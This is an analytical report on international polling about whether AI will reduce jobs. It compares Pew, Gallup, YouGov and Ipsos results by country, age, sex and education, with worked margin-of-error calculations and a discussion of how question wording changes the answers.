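South Korea is the hardest case to explain by general pessimism. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share among the 25 countries surveyed. In the 2024 data, South Koreans were also consistently more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Yet in 2026, 76% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Many of them seem to like the technology and also expect it to replace workers. These views are consistent, since an AI system good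 enough to perform surgery might well be good enough to do office work too.

Gallup found a similar split in a separate poll, also of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This counts against the idea that people in rich countries fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. It doesn't show that using AI causes the worry, since the comparison is again between countries.

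Rich countries generally have older populations than middle-income ones. The median age is close to 50 in Japan and about 18 in Nigeria. This difference may narrow the income gap rather than help explain it. The News International reports that in Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, adults under 35 are more likely than older people to fear that AI will take jobs. If that holds generally, having a younger population should raise the fewer-jobs share in middle-income countries.

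People in an ageing society might also be less likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, because workers are scarce. Japan's relatively low share would fit this, since a machine that does a retired person's work need not put anyone out of a job. South Korea again doesn't fit, because its birth rate is even lower than Japan's but its fewer-jobs share is 27 points higher.

### Telling the explanations apart

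Income, awareness, office work and an older population tend to go together, so a chart of 37 countries can't show which of them matters. Pew's interview methods add to the problem. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) shows that interviews for the 2025 survey were by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in middle-income countries. People can answer differently face to face, so some of the income pattern could come from the method. Comparing rich countries that used different methods would give an idea of the size of this effect.

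The survey can test whether awareness and uncertainty help explain the difference between richer and middle-income countries, because Pew asked the same people about AI and about jobs. An analyst with the individual answers could build a model that uses each person's awareness, age and education, along with their country's income, to predict whether they expect fewer jobs. If adding awareness to the model greatly reduced the effect of the country's income, that would support Fagan's explanation. The analyst should run the model with and without the people who were not sure, because awareness may affect whether people make a forecast more than what they forecast.

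Even that would not prove that hearing about AI causes people to expect job losses, since people who already worry about their jobs may read more about AI. A stronger test would be to follow the same people over time, or to give information about AI to a randomly chosen group and then ask everyone about jobs.

Testing whether the kind of work people do explains the difference requires data from outside the survey. Each respondent's occupation would have to be matched to an index of AI exposure, such as the ILO's. If exposure mattered, office workers in India should answer more like office workers in France than like Indian farmers. Economic optimism is easier to study if the same respondents also answered questions about their country's economy and their children's prospects.

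## Comparing age, sex, education and income groups

The age gap in expectations appears in both high-income and middle-income countries. The News International reports that adults aged 18 to 34 are more likely than older people to expect job losses in seven countries. Four are high-income (Canada, France, Singapore and Sweden) and three are middle-income (India, Indonesia and Malaysia). The gap is not universal, as TechSpot reports it only in "a number of countries".

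Whether there is an age gap in the United States depends on which ages one compares. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* reports that 73% of Americans under 30 expect fewer jobs, up sharply since 2024 and about the same as the share among those aged 30 to 64. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that Americans aged 65 and over are a bit less likely to expect losses. Their share is probably in the 60s, since the figure for all adults is 71%.

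### Margins of error for smaller groups

A national sample of about 1,000 people might include only 250 aged 18 to 34. If half of them expect fewer jobs, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250) = 1.96 × 0.0316 ≈ 0.062, or ±6.2 points

That margin is twice the one for the whole sample because the group is a quarter as large. The margin for the gap between two groups is even wider, and the table shows it for shares near 50%.

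| People in the two groups | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | ±6.2 points |
| 250 and 500 | ±7.6 points |
| 250 and 250 | ±8.8 points |
| 150 and 500 | ±9.1 points |

The margin of error for comparing men with women is close to the one in the first row, since each is about half of the sample. Age comparisons are less precise because some age groups are small. People under 35 are only about a fifth of adults in Japan, and people over 50 are a similarly small share in Nigeria. Weighting and the clustering of interviews in neighbourhoods widen all of these margins. If they reduce the effective sample size by a third, the ±8.8 points become ±10.7.

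A country can therefore have a real age gap that the survey is too small to detect. Suppose that in all 37 countries young people were 6 points more likely than older people to expect fewer jobs, and that Pew interviewed 250 young and 500 older people in each. Pew would find young people more pessimistic by more than the margin of error in only about a dozen countries. A reader might then conclude that young people are more pessimistic in a third of the countries and no different elsewhere, even though the true gap is the same in all 37.

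Chance can also produce a gap in the survey where the population has none. If no country had a true age difference, about two of the 37 would still show a gap larger than the margin of error, and each gap would be as likely to favour the old as the young. Seven countries with gaps of that size, all in the same direction, would be far too many for chance to explain. An age gap in a single country, particularly one of 8 or 9 points, is weaker evidence of a true difference.

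The average gap across countries is much more precise than the gap in any one country. If each country's gap has a margin of error of ±7.6 points, the average of all 37 has a margin of about ±1.2. An analyst who wants to know whether young people generally expect more job losses should calculate that average, not just count the countries with large gaps.

### Education and household income

TechSpot reports that in many of the middle-income countries, wealthier and more educated people are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. People in rich countries are likewise more likely to expect this than people in middle-income countries. But much of the gap within the middle-income countries arises because people with lower incomes and less education are more often unsure.

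The invented middle-income country F shows how uncertainty can produce such a gap. In the table, 45% of people with more education expect fewer jobs. The last two columns show two possible sets of answers from people with less education. In both, 27% expect fewer jobs, so the gap is 18 points.

| | More education | Less education, often unsure | Less education, often disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
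| Fewer jobs | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Not much difference | 20% | 12% | 30% |
| More jobs | 10% | 6% | 18% |
| Not sure | 25% | 55% | 25% |
| **"Fewer jobs" among those with a definite answer** | **60%** | **60%** | **36%** |

In the middle column, less educated people are much more likely to be unsure, but those who make a forecast divide exactly as the more educated do. In the last column, the two groups are equally sure but hold different views. A chart showing only the fewer-jobs share would look the same in both cases.

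The "more jobs" answer helps tell them apart. If better-educated people are more likely to give each of the answers "fewer jobs", "more jobs" and "not much difference", as in the middle column, they are mainly more willing to make a forecast. If they are more likely to say "fewer jobs" but less likely to say "more jobs", the groups disagree. Many middle-income countries are closer to the middle column, given Pew's finding about uncertainty. Describing educated people there as much more pessimistic about AI would be misleading, because many less educated people have no forecast.

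Here too, leaving out people who were unsure makes the groups smaller. With 500 people at each level of education in country F, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about ±5.8 points. In the middle column, only 375 of the more educated and 225 of the less educated gave a definite answer, so the margin for the difference between the two 60% figures is about ±8.1 points. Those who gave a definite answer could therefore still differ modestly by education, but not by a large amount.

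"More educated" also means different things in different countries. In its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center counted people in middle-income countries as more educated if they had finished upper secondary school, so an Indonesian shop assistant who had done so would be in the higher group. In rich countries, Pew usually requires education beyond secondary school. It usually divides income groups at roughly the national median, so a household in the upper half in Kenya may be much poorer than one in the lower half in Australia. The groups are suitable for comparisons within a country, but not for comparing one country's "rich" with another's.

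Education and income also overlap, since people with more schooling tend to earn more. A 15-point gap by education and another by income could be largely the same gap measured twice. Separating them would require comparing people with the same income but different schooling, and in a national sample of 1,000 those groups quickly become too small to compare.

The pattern looks different in a European Commission survey, where younger, lower-income and less educated workers were the most afraid of displacement (The Next Web, 2026). This does not contradict Pew's result, because asking workers whether they fear displacement is closer to asking about their own jobs.

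### Uncertainty and age

Older people may also be less likely to expect fewer jobs because more of them are unsure. Americans' answers to a different question, in February 2026, show how much this can matter. Pew asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* gives these figures:

| Effect of AI on society | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
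|---|---|---|
| Negative | 48% | 35% |
| Positive | 14% | 15% |
| Not sure | 8% | 21% |
| Equally positive and negative, or no answer | 30% | 29% |

Young adults are 13 points more likely than older adults to expect a negative effect, and older adults are 13 points more likely to be unsure. The two groups hardly differ on the other answers. Uncertainty would explain the whole gap only if all the unsure older adults would have said "negative" had they made up their minds.

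A fairer calculation treats each group's "negative" share as the product of two numbers. One is *d*, the share of the group who were not unsure. The other is *f*, the share of those people who said "negative". For the young, *d* is 0.92 and *f* is 48/92, or 0.52. For the old, *d* is 0.79 and *f* is 35/79, or 0.44. The gap then divides into two parts:

gap = (difference in *d*) × (average *f*) + (difference in *f*) × (average *d*)

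Uncertainty accounts for 0.13 × 0.48, or about 6 points, of the age gap, and opinion accounts for 0.08 × 0.855, or about 7 points. So about half of the gap would remain if the two groups were equally sure.

The same calculation works for the jobs question, with "fewer jobs" in place of "negative". It needs each age group's not-sure share as well as its fewer-jobs share. Until someone has done it for Canada, India and the others, the age gap there shows only that young people are more likely to predict losses, not how far older people disagree with them.

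### Women and men

Women are more likely than men to expect fewer jobs, mainly in high-income countries. In many surveys women also choose "not sure" more often than men. If they do so here, the difference between the sexes would be larger among people who gave a definite answer than among all adults. For example, if 64% of women and 60% of men expected fewer jobs, and 18% of women and 10% of men were unsure, the gap among all adults would be only 4 points, less than the margin of error for a sample of 500 women and 500 men. Among those with a definite answer, it would be 11 points (78% of women and 67% of men).

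The difference may come from the kind of work women do. The ILO's exposure index put about 10% of women's jobs in high-income countries in the most exposed category, compared with under 4% of men's. Women hold more of the clerical jobs, which AI can do relatively well. This would fit a gap that appears mainly in rich countries. But men can see the risk to clerical work as easily as women can. Comparing female and male office workers would help test whether occupation explains the gap, which would be likelier if the gap nearly disappeared among them.

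### Why young people might expect more losses

The most common explanation is that employers are hiring fewer beginners. The Next Web cites a Harvard study that found that start-ups built around AI hire fewer junior staff and more experienced people. The Next Web also says workers with established careers have grown more positive about AI, which would make sense if AI benefits experienced workers. A graduate who can't find a first job has a more direct reason to expect job losses than a 50-year-old manager whose work has become easier.

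However, it is not settled that AI is causing weak hiring. The AI boom coincided with a weaker labour market, and The Next Web mentions a study that attributes the problem more to general weakness in hiring than to AI. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) points to remote work and to employers who are less inclined to train inexperienced people. It also suggests that alarming headlines and predictions of mass job losses affect young adults' mood. These explanations are compatible. An employer may turn down a young applicant because nobody is in the office to train her, but she may blame AI because of what she has read, and her answer to Pew would reflect that belief.

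The American figures don't fit well with the idea that experience makes people less pessimistic. Americans aged 30 to 64 have had time to establish themselves, yet they are as likely as the under-30s to expect fewer jobs. They may feel that their own jobs are safe and expect the losses to fall on beginners.

The 20-year horizon could matter too. A 25-year-old today will be 45 in 2046, with two decades of work still ahead, while a 70-year-old will be 90. Younger people have more reason to have thought about the question, which might make them more willing to give a forecast of any kind.

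In middle-income countries, education may explain part of the age gap, because young adults there have often had much more schooling than older adults. Suppose 70% of the young and 30% of the old have finished upper secondary school, and that at every age, 50% of those who finished expect fewer jobs, compared with 30% of those who did not. Then 44% of the young and 36% of the old would expect fewer jobs, an 8-point gap even though age itself has no effect. Comparing young and old people with the same schooling would show whether this explains the gap in India, Indonesia and Malaysia.

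Pew's jobs question does not test any of these explanations because it covers what people expect, not why they expect it. Researchers could use the survey's data on age and education to make the comparison by schooling. To test the hiring explanation, they would have to ask people whether they had recently looked for work and what they thought had made it hard to find.

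## What the same people said about inequality, daily life and regulation

A person can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting it to make society less equal or disliking it in everyday life. Pew asked the same respondents about inequality and daily life, and asked some of them whom they trust to regulate AI.

### The gap between rich and poor

In all 37 countries, including Nigeria, which was an exception on jobs, more people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, АПН reports. As with jobs, the pessimistic answer is more common in richer countries.

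The five countries where people most often expect a wider gap are also the top five for expecting fewer jobs, although the United Kingdom and Canada tie for fifth place on jobs. If the two questions were unrelated, such a match would happen less than once in 200,000 times. But this comparison is between countries, so it doesn't show how many of the people who expect fewer jobs also expect a wider gap.

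In South Korea, 76% expect fewer jobs and 54% expect a wider gap, so at least 22% expect fewer jobs but not a wider gap. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each of the five countries.

| Country | Fewer jobs | Wider gap | Fewer jobs but not a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% | at least 22% |
| Australia | 76% | 52% | at least 24% |
| United States | 71% | 46% | at least 25% |
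| Greece | 68% | 42% | at least 26% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% | at least 20% |

In these countries, roughly a third or more of the people who expect job losses do not predict more inequality. They may be unsure or think the gap will stay about the same. Jobs could disappear without the gap growing if AI mainly replaced well-paid lawyers and programmers. The gap could also widen without job losses if most of the profits from AI went to people who were already rich.

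South Korea and Australia are the only countries where a majority expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, and Australia's 52% is within the margin of error of an even split. Far fewer people expect AI to narrow the gap, though some AI executives have claimed it will, according to TechSpot. In most of the 37 countries, no more than 10% of adults expect this, according to АПН. The highest share is 24%, in Pakistan, and even there more people expect the gap to widen.

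People on the left tend to worry more about inequality whatever its cause, so in a country where left and right are far apart, the figure may reflect people's politics as much as their views on AI.

In the United States, Pew also asked a separate question about the gap between rich and poor countries. The options in the questionnaire were that AI will increase this gap, decrease it or not make much difference, along with "not sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the results, published with other findings on AI and world leadership, 51% of Americans expected AI to increase the gap. That figure is easy to confuse with the 46% who expect a wider gap between rich and poor people.

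### Concern and excitement about daily life

Pew also asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Across the 37 countries, a median of 37% are more concerned and 41% are equally concerned and excited. In the United States, 52% are more concerned, 9% are more excited and 37% are equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

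The "equally" answer is hard to interpret because the question has no "neither" option. It suits people with strong hopes and strong fears, but it is also the natural choice for people with hardly any feelings about AI, so the 41% doesn't measure how many people are torn.

According to АПН, concern about AI in daily life is most common in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%). Australia, the United States and Canada are also among the countries where the largest shares of people expect fewer jobs. Brazilians are as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, but the share who expect fewer jobs is at least 11 points lower in Brazil. Their concern may have more to do with issues such as fraud, privacy or false information.

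News reports differ on where excitement is more common than concern. TechSpot names only Israel, while АПН lists Israel, Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Both could be right if TechSpot counts only leads larger than the margin of error, as Pew usually does when describing its results, and АПН counts every country where the excited share is higher. The table shows what this would mean for samples of 1,000, using the margin-of-error formula for a gap between two answers in the same sample.

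| Country | More excited | Share more concerned if excitement clearly leads | Share more concerned if the lead is within the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 29% | 24% or less | 25–28% |
| Ghana | 27% | 22% or less | 23–26% |
| Nigeria | 25% | 20% or less | 21–24% |
| South Korea | 21% | 17% or less | 18–20% |
| Bangladesh | 10% | 7% or less | 8–9% |

If this explanation is correct, Israel belongs in the third column and the other four countries in the last. The appendix tables in Pew's report give the share of people concerned in each country, which is needed to check this. Israel is the only country that both outlets name, so until someone checks the tables, it is safer to describe the other four as roughly even.

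Excitement can lead concern even when few people hold either view, as in Bangladesh. If 10% of Bangladeshis are more excited than concerned and fewer than 10% are more concerned than excited, over 80% either felt both equally or gave no answer. Non-response could account for much of this. In Pew's 2025 survey, people in several countries who were online less often were less likely to answer the question.

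### Young adults and daily life

Older people are still more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, АПН reports, but young adults are more pessimistic about jobs in a number of countries. A 25-year-old may enjoy using AI every day and still expect it to take over the kind of job she is applying for.

The gap between generations is shrinking, as the recent growth in concern has come from young people, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026) also describes growing concern among young people in many places, and among Hungarians in general. Samples of young adults are small, so a rise of a few points in any one of these countries could be chance, but several large rises in the same direction are less likely to be.

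In the United States, young adults' concern about AI has already caught up with that of people in their 30s and 40s and people aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, 2026). About half or more of every age group is mainly concerned.

### South Korea

South Korea has the highest share of people expecting a wider gap between rich and poor and ties with Australia for the highest share expecting fewer jobs. Yet few South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI in daily life. That share was 16% in 2025, and it is still no higher than 21% if АПН is right that more South Koreans are now mainly excited than mainly concerned.

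That means at least 55% of South Korean adults (76 minus 21) expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but are not mainly concerned about AI in daily life. In Australia, where 53% are mainly concerned, the same calculation gives a minimum of 23%.

Most of those South Koreans are probably not mainly excited about AI either. Only 21% of the country's adults are, and all of them could be among the 24% who did not answer "fewer jobs". Subtracting the 21% from the 55% leaves at least 34% of adults who expect fewer jobs and either feel equally concerned and excited or gave no answer. The most common view in South Korea may therefore be that AI will lead to fewer jobs and that its spread is both good and bad.

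The answers can differ so much partly because the jobs question calls for a forecast about the whole country, while the daily-life question is about how people feel about a technology they may already use for translation, homework or customer service.

Other research also finds that attitudes depend on what the AI is doing. Bautista and colleagues analysed 2024 data from 29 countries, in which about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car and about half with being operated on by a robot. South Koreans were relatively comfortable with the car and the robot surgeon, which fits their low concern about AI's effect on daily life.

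South Koreans who have heard the most about AI may be the most likely both to be excited about it and to expect it to take jobs. In 2025, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Pew found the same tendency in many other countries. Fagan said of the 2026 results that greater awareness also goes with a stronger expectation of job losses. Checking whether both patterns hold among individual South Koreans would require their individual answers from 2026.

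Fewer jobs may also sound less alarming in South Korea because its birth rate is so low, and some respondents may expect AI to do work that nobody would be available to do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the change as harmless would have little reason to expect a wider gap between rich and poor. At least 30% of South Koreans (76 plus 54, minus 100) expect both fewer jobs and a wider gap. No more than 21% are mainly concerned about AI in daily life, so some people who expect both are not mainly concerned.

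A high share of people expecting fewer jobs is therefore poor evidence that a country is hostile to AI. Even in the United States, where concern is much higher, some people who expect job losses want the country to lead in AI. In the same June survey, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Because 71% expect fewer jobs, at least 14% of Americans must both expect job losses and consider US leadership extremely or very important.

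### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew asked people in only some of the 37 countries about their trust in China, the United States and the European Union (EU) to regulate AI. The News International gives medians for seven middle-income countries, while *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, refers to 12 countries and regions.

In 2026, Pew probably asked the trust question only in the 12 places that were not in its 2025 survey, which had already asked the other 25 about trust. The places that trust China more than the United States or the EU (Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem) are all among those 12. Ten of the 12 are middle-income, so the medians, which are based on seven countries, would leave out some of the middle-income places.

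The table shows these medians alongside the results for the other 25 countries, which come from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

| Median share who trust each to regulate AI | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven middle-income countries, 2026 | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| 25 countries, 2025 | 27% | 37% | 53% |

The order is reversed, with China first in the top row and last in the bottom one. The two rows cover different countries, so they don't show that trust in China rose by 16 points in a year. Nine of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey are EU members, which raises the EU's figure slightly. Median trust in the EU was 54% in those nine and 48% in the rest. China also had more active distrust in 2025, when a median of 60% did not trust it to regulate AI effectively.

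The seven countries are too few to represent the middle-income world. If Pew asked only the newcomers, the group leaves out India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, and a few countries in South and Southeast Asia could largely determine its median. A writer can fairly say that China is the most trusted of the three in several middle-income countries, but not that the world trusts China most.

People's general opinions of the three powers probably explain part of the result. Fagan pointed out that views of China have become more favourable in many middle-income countries over the past year. Miner (2026) reports in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* that views of the United States worsened at the same time. Few people in Sri Lanka or Pakistan are likely to know much about Chinese or European rules on AI, so many may have answered based on how they feel about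 each power.

Trust in a country is also different from how advanced people think its technology is. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust.

The trust results can't show whether people who expect job losses favour a particular regulator. The seven countries where the largest shares of people expect fewer jobs were all in the 2025 survey. If Pew asked about trust in 2026 only in countries new to the survey, it doesn't have answers to both questions from the same people in those seven. Even if it did, respondents who trust the EU or China to regulate AI effectively could have been thinking of privacy, fraud or children's safety rather than jobs.

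## Comparing with earlier years and other polls

The United States is the only one of the 37 countries where Pew had asked the jobs question before. Pew first asked it there in August 2024, for a report that compared the public with AI experts, and again in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the full answers for both years.

| Answer | August 2024 | June 2026 | Change in points |
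|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 71% | +7 |
| Will not make much difference | 14% | 10% | −4 |
| More jobs | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Not sure | 16% | 14% | −2 |

The rise in the fewer-jobs share is very unlikely to be due to chance. The margin of error was ±1.8 points in 2026, and if it was about the same in 2024, the margin on the change is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about ±2.5 points. A change of method doesn't explain the rise either, because both surveys that asked the jobs question came after June 2024, when Pew's panel surveys stopped being entirely online, and both included some telephone interviews.

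Part of the rise comes from fewer people being unsure. In 2024, 83% of Americans gave one of the three definite answers, and 77% of those expected fewer jobs. In 2026, the figures were 86% and 83%. If we split the 7-point rise the same way as the age gap in views of AI's effect on society, about 2 points come from more people giving a definite answer and about 5 from a larger share of them expecting fewer jobs.

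These are net changes, so some Americans may have moved from "fewer jobs" to "more jobs" while others moved the other way. Two surveys also can't show when the change happened. The share could have risen steadily over the 22 months, or jumped in the spring of 2026.

### The American trend by age and party

McClain and Park (2026) break down the answers about jobs by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. They also give the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

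| Age | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Mainly concerned, 2024 | Mainly concerned, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | 39% | 55% | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | 47% | 51% | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | 56% | 47% | −9 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 59% | 59% | 0 |

The 12-point rise among people under 30 is the clearest of the four. With 500 young adults in each survey, its margin of error would be about ±6 points before adjusting for weighting. With 900 people in each of the two oldest groups, the margins would be a little over ±4 points. The 3-point rise among those aged 50 to 64 could therefore be chance, and the 5-point rise among those over 65 is borderline.

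Most of the 7-point US rise came from people under 50. Roughly 20% of American adults are under 30, 33% are 30 to 49, 24% are 50 to 64 and 23% are older. Multiplying each group's change by its share of the population gives contributions of 2.4, 2.6, 0.7 and 1.2 points, which add up to about 7. Adults under 30 account for about a third of the increase, though they are only a fifth of the adult population.

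A change in general concern about AI does not fully explain why more Americans expect job losses. The share of all U.S. adults who were mainly concerned about AI in daily life barely changed, from 51% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell by 9 points, but they were no less likely than before to expect job losses. Both shares clearly rose only among young adults.

General concern had grown earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Job loss was already among the main reasons for concern in 2021, according to McClain and Park. The expectation of job losses may therefore also have been rising before 2024, but Pew didn't ask this question then.

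McClain and Park do not break the jobs answers down by party. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life in 2025. In 2021 and 2023, the share was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The national figure barely moved between 2023 and 2025, so the gap probably closed because Democrats became more concerned and Republicans less.

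Worry about one's own household does differ by party. Konduparty reports in the American Bazaar that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from around June 2026, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. This may be because Democrats more often work in office jobs that AI can affect, or because they were gloomier about the economy in general under a Republican president. Neither the concern figures nor the household figures show how each party's answers to the jobs question have changed over time.

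### Pew's earlier international surveys

Pew had asked people outside the United States about machines and work before, but never with this question. In one such survey, published in 2018 and covering ten advanced and emerging economies, large majorities said robots and computers would probably or definitely do much of the work currently done by humans within 50 years. Pew then asked what would follow if that happened, including whether ordinary people would have a hard time finding jobs.

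Answers to that survey can't be used as an earlier measure of the share of people expecting fewer jobs, because someone could expect robots to do most of today's work and still expect as many jobs as before. Machines now do much of the farm work that people did in 1900, but there are more jobs today. The follow-up question about finding work is closer to the 2026 question, but it asked people to assume that widespread automation had already happened. Its time horizon was also 30 years longer, and "robots and computers" may have made people think more of factory machines than of programs that write.

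Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, published in 2020, covered 20 places. Pew asked people whether AI had been mostly a good or a bad thing for society, and whether using robots to automate many jobs had been good or bad. A median of 48% said this automation had been good, and 42% said it had been bad.

The difference between that 42% and the 2026 median of 46% who expect fewer jobs doesn't show that pessimism grew. In 2020 Pew asked people to judge automation so far, while in 2026 it asked them to predict AI's effect on jobs. Someone who thinks robots have spared people from dangerous work can call them a good thing and also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The countries differ as well. The 2020 survey included Russia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, which are not among the 37, and it included no country in Africa.

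In 2020, men, younger adults and people with more education were often the most likely to see AI as good for society. In Pew Research Center's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, young adults still tended to be more enthusiastic about AI in daily life.

The 2025 and 2026 surveys shared some questions, including the one on concern and excitement. In 2025, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were mainly excited. The median for concern was 37% in 2026, but the 12 places Pew had added were mostly middle-income, which probably pulled the median down. The rise in the original 25 countries could therefore be larger than 3 points.

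Even if comparable surveys showed concern about AI rising, that would be weak evidence that more people expect it to lead to fewer jobs. In South Korea, concern is low, but the share of people who expect fewer jobs is high. Pew has earlier figures on that expectation only for the United States, so they can't show the international trend implied by "now" in Euronews's headline.

### Other recent international polls

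Other polling firms have asked about AI in many countries. Gallup International asked people about their own jobs, as The Express Tribune reports, and YouGov asked about both people's own jobs and jobs in their country. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* summarises a Public First poll, which Constantin also covered in June 2026. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) presents the fifth edition of the firm's yearly AI Monitor.

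| Poll | Countries and dates | Question | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 37 countries, February to June 2026 | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in your country over the next 20 years? | Median of 46% fewer, 9% more, 25% not sure |
| YouGov | 9 Western countries, August 2025 | Will more jobs be lost to AI or created by it? | 45–66% more lost, 6–14% more created, 11–23% about even |
| Gallup International | 61 countries, 60,458 adults, October 2025 to January 2026 | Are you worried that AI could replace your job? | 36% worried, 46% not worried, 14% not in the workforce |
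| Public First | 15 countries, over 18,000 people, published June 2026 | What are your top concerns for the next five years? | Just over a third included AI development |
| Ipsos | 32 countries, published June 2026 | Does AI make you excited or nervous? How has it affected your life and work? | Excitement and nervousness almost equal; 62% of workers say AI saved them time |

Only the YouGov question is similar to Pew's. "More jobs lost" was by far the most common answer in all nine countries YouGov surveyed, which is consistent with Pew's results. All nine are rich Western countries, however, so the poll can't be used to check Pew's results for Asia, Africa or Latin America.

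The Gallup International survey covers the most countries but combines several methods. Interviews were online in 37 countries, face to face in 13 and by telephone in 11. Pollsters chose people at random in only 26 countries. In 33 they used quotas, filling a set number of places for each age group, sex and so on with whomever they could reach. A quota sample can match the population on those traits and still miss people who are hard to reach. In four countries the sample covered only cities.

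Public First found that job displacement was among the most common fears about AI, alongside misuse of AI and the loss of human control. GZERO Media gives no percentage for job displacement. The third of people who named AI as a top concern chose it over problems such as immigration and energy security, so the figure measures how AI ranks among other worries. Someone certain that AI will cut jobs may still worry more about a war.

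The Ipsos series is the most useful of the four for changes over time. Ipsos reports a sudden shift in attitudes between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little movement since. General concern about AI in the United States also jumped between those years and then levelled off. These figures don't show whether expectations about jobs were equally stable, and in the United States they weren't.

One international series does track expectations of job loss. Human Resources Online reports on a global survey in which an average of 65% thought AI may lead to job losses, barely changed from 64% a year earlier. The American rise from 64% to 71% is not directly comparable, because it took place over nearly two years and on a different question.

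The more optimistic 37-country poll that Diego-Rosell describes is by Gallup, a separate company from Gallup International. It doesn't contradict Pew's results, because it is about feelings towards AI in general.

### How the wording changes the answer

The effect of wording is easiest to see in the United States, where pollsters have asked about AI and work in many ways.

Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) reports answers to an agree-or-disagree question about the next ten years. Ticong's *71% of Americans Say AI Could ‘Put People Out of Work Permanently’* (2025) covers an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll. The table lists these results alongside Americans' answers to other questions.

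| What Americans were asked about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs in the country within 20 years | Pew, June 2026 | 71% expect this |
| Widespread job losses within ten years | Verasight, May 2026 | 68% agree |
| AI putting people out of work permanently | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 71% fear this |
| Job loss for oneself or a household member | Reuters/Ipsos, around June 2026 | 53% worried |
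| One's own future career | YouGov, August 2025 | 33–36% worried |
| One's own current job | YouGov, August 2025 | 16–27% of workers worried |

The last two rows are ranges, the first for the four English-speaking countries in the poll and the second for all nine. Both include the American figure.

Whether a poll asks about the country's jobs or the respondent's own makes the largest difference. In the YouGov poll, at least 45% of respondents in every country thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, while no more than 27% of workers in any country worried about their current job. Both results come from the same survey, so different sampling methods can't explain the gap, although only people in work answered about their current job.

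The two results are compatible, since people can expect others to lose their jobs while keeping their own. They may well be too confident about their own prospects, but the difference between the two results doesn't prove it alone.

A question about the household falls in between. If 27% of workers worry about their own job, and the worries of two workers in a household are unrelated, the chance that at least one is worried is 1 − 0.73², or 47%. That is not far from the 53% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Retired people can also say yes to the household question if they live with someone who works.

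The Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025 and Pew's 2026 survey both have a figure of 71% for Americans, but the questions were different. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% were afraid that AI could put people out of work, while in Pew's survey 71% thought it would lead to fewer jobs. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, as most people who insure a house against fire do, and they can expect something without worrying about it, for instance if they are about to retire. The match between the two figures is a coincidence and gives no information about timing, so it doesn't show that the whole American increase from Pew's 64% in 2024 had happened by August 2025.

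AI has more time to have an effect when a poll asks about a longer period. In the YouGov poll, 33–36% of people in the English-speaking countries were worried about their future career, but only 16–27% of workers were worried about their current job. The difference is larger for young adults in those countries, as 40–49% of people aged 18 to 29 were worried about their future career, while no more than 31% of young adults in any of the nine countries were worried about their current job.

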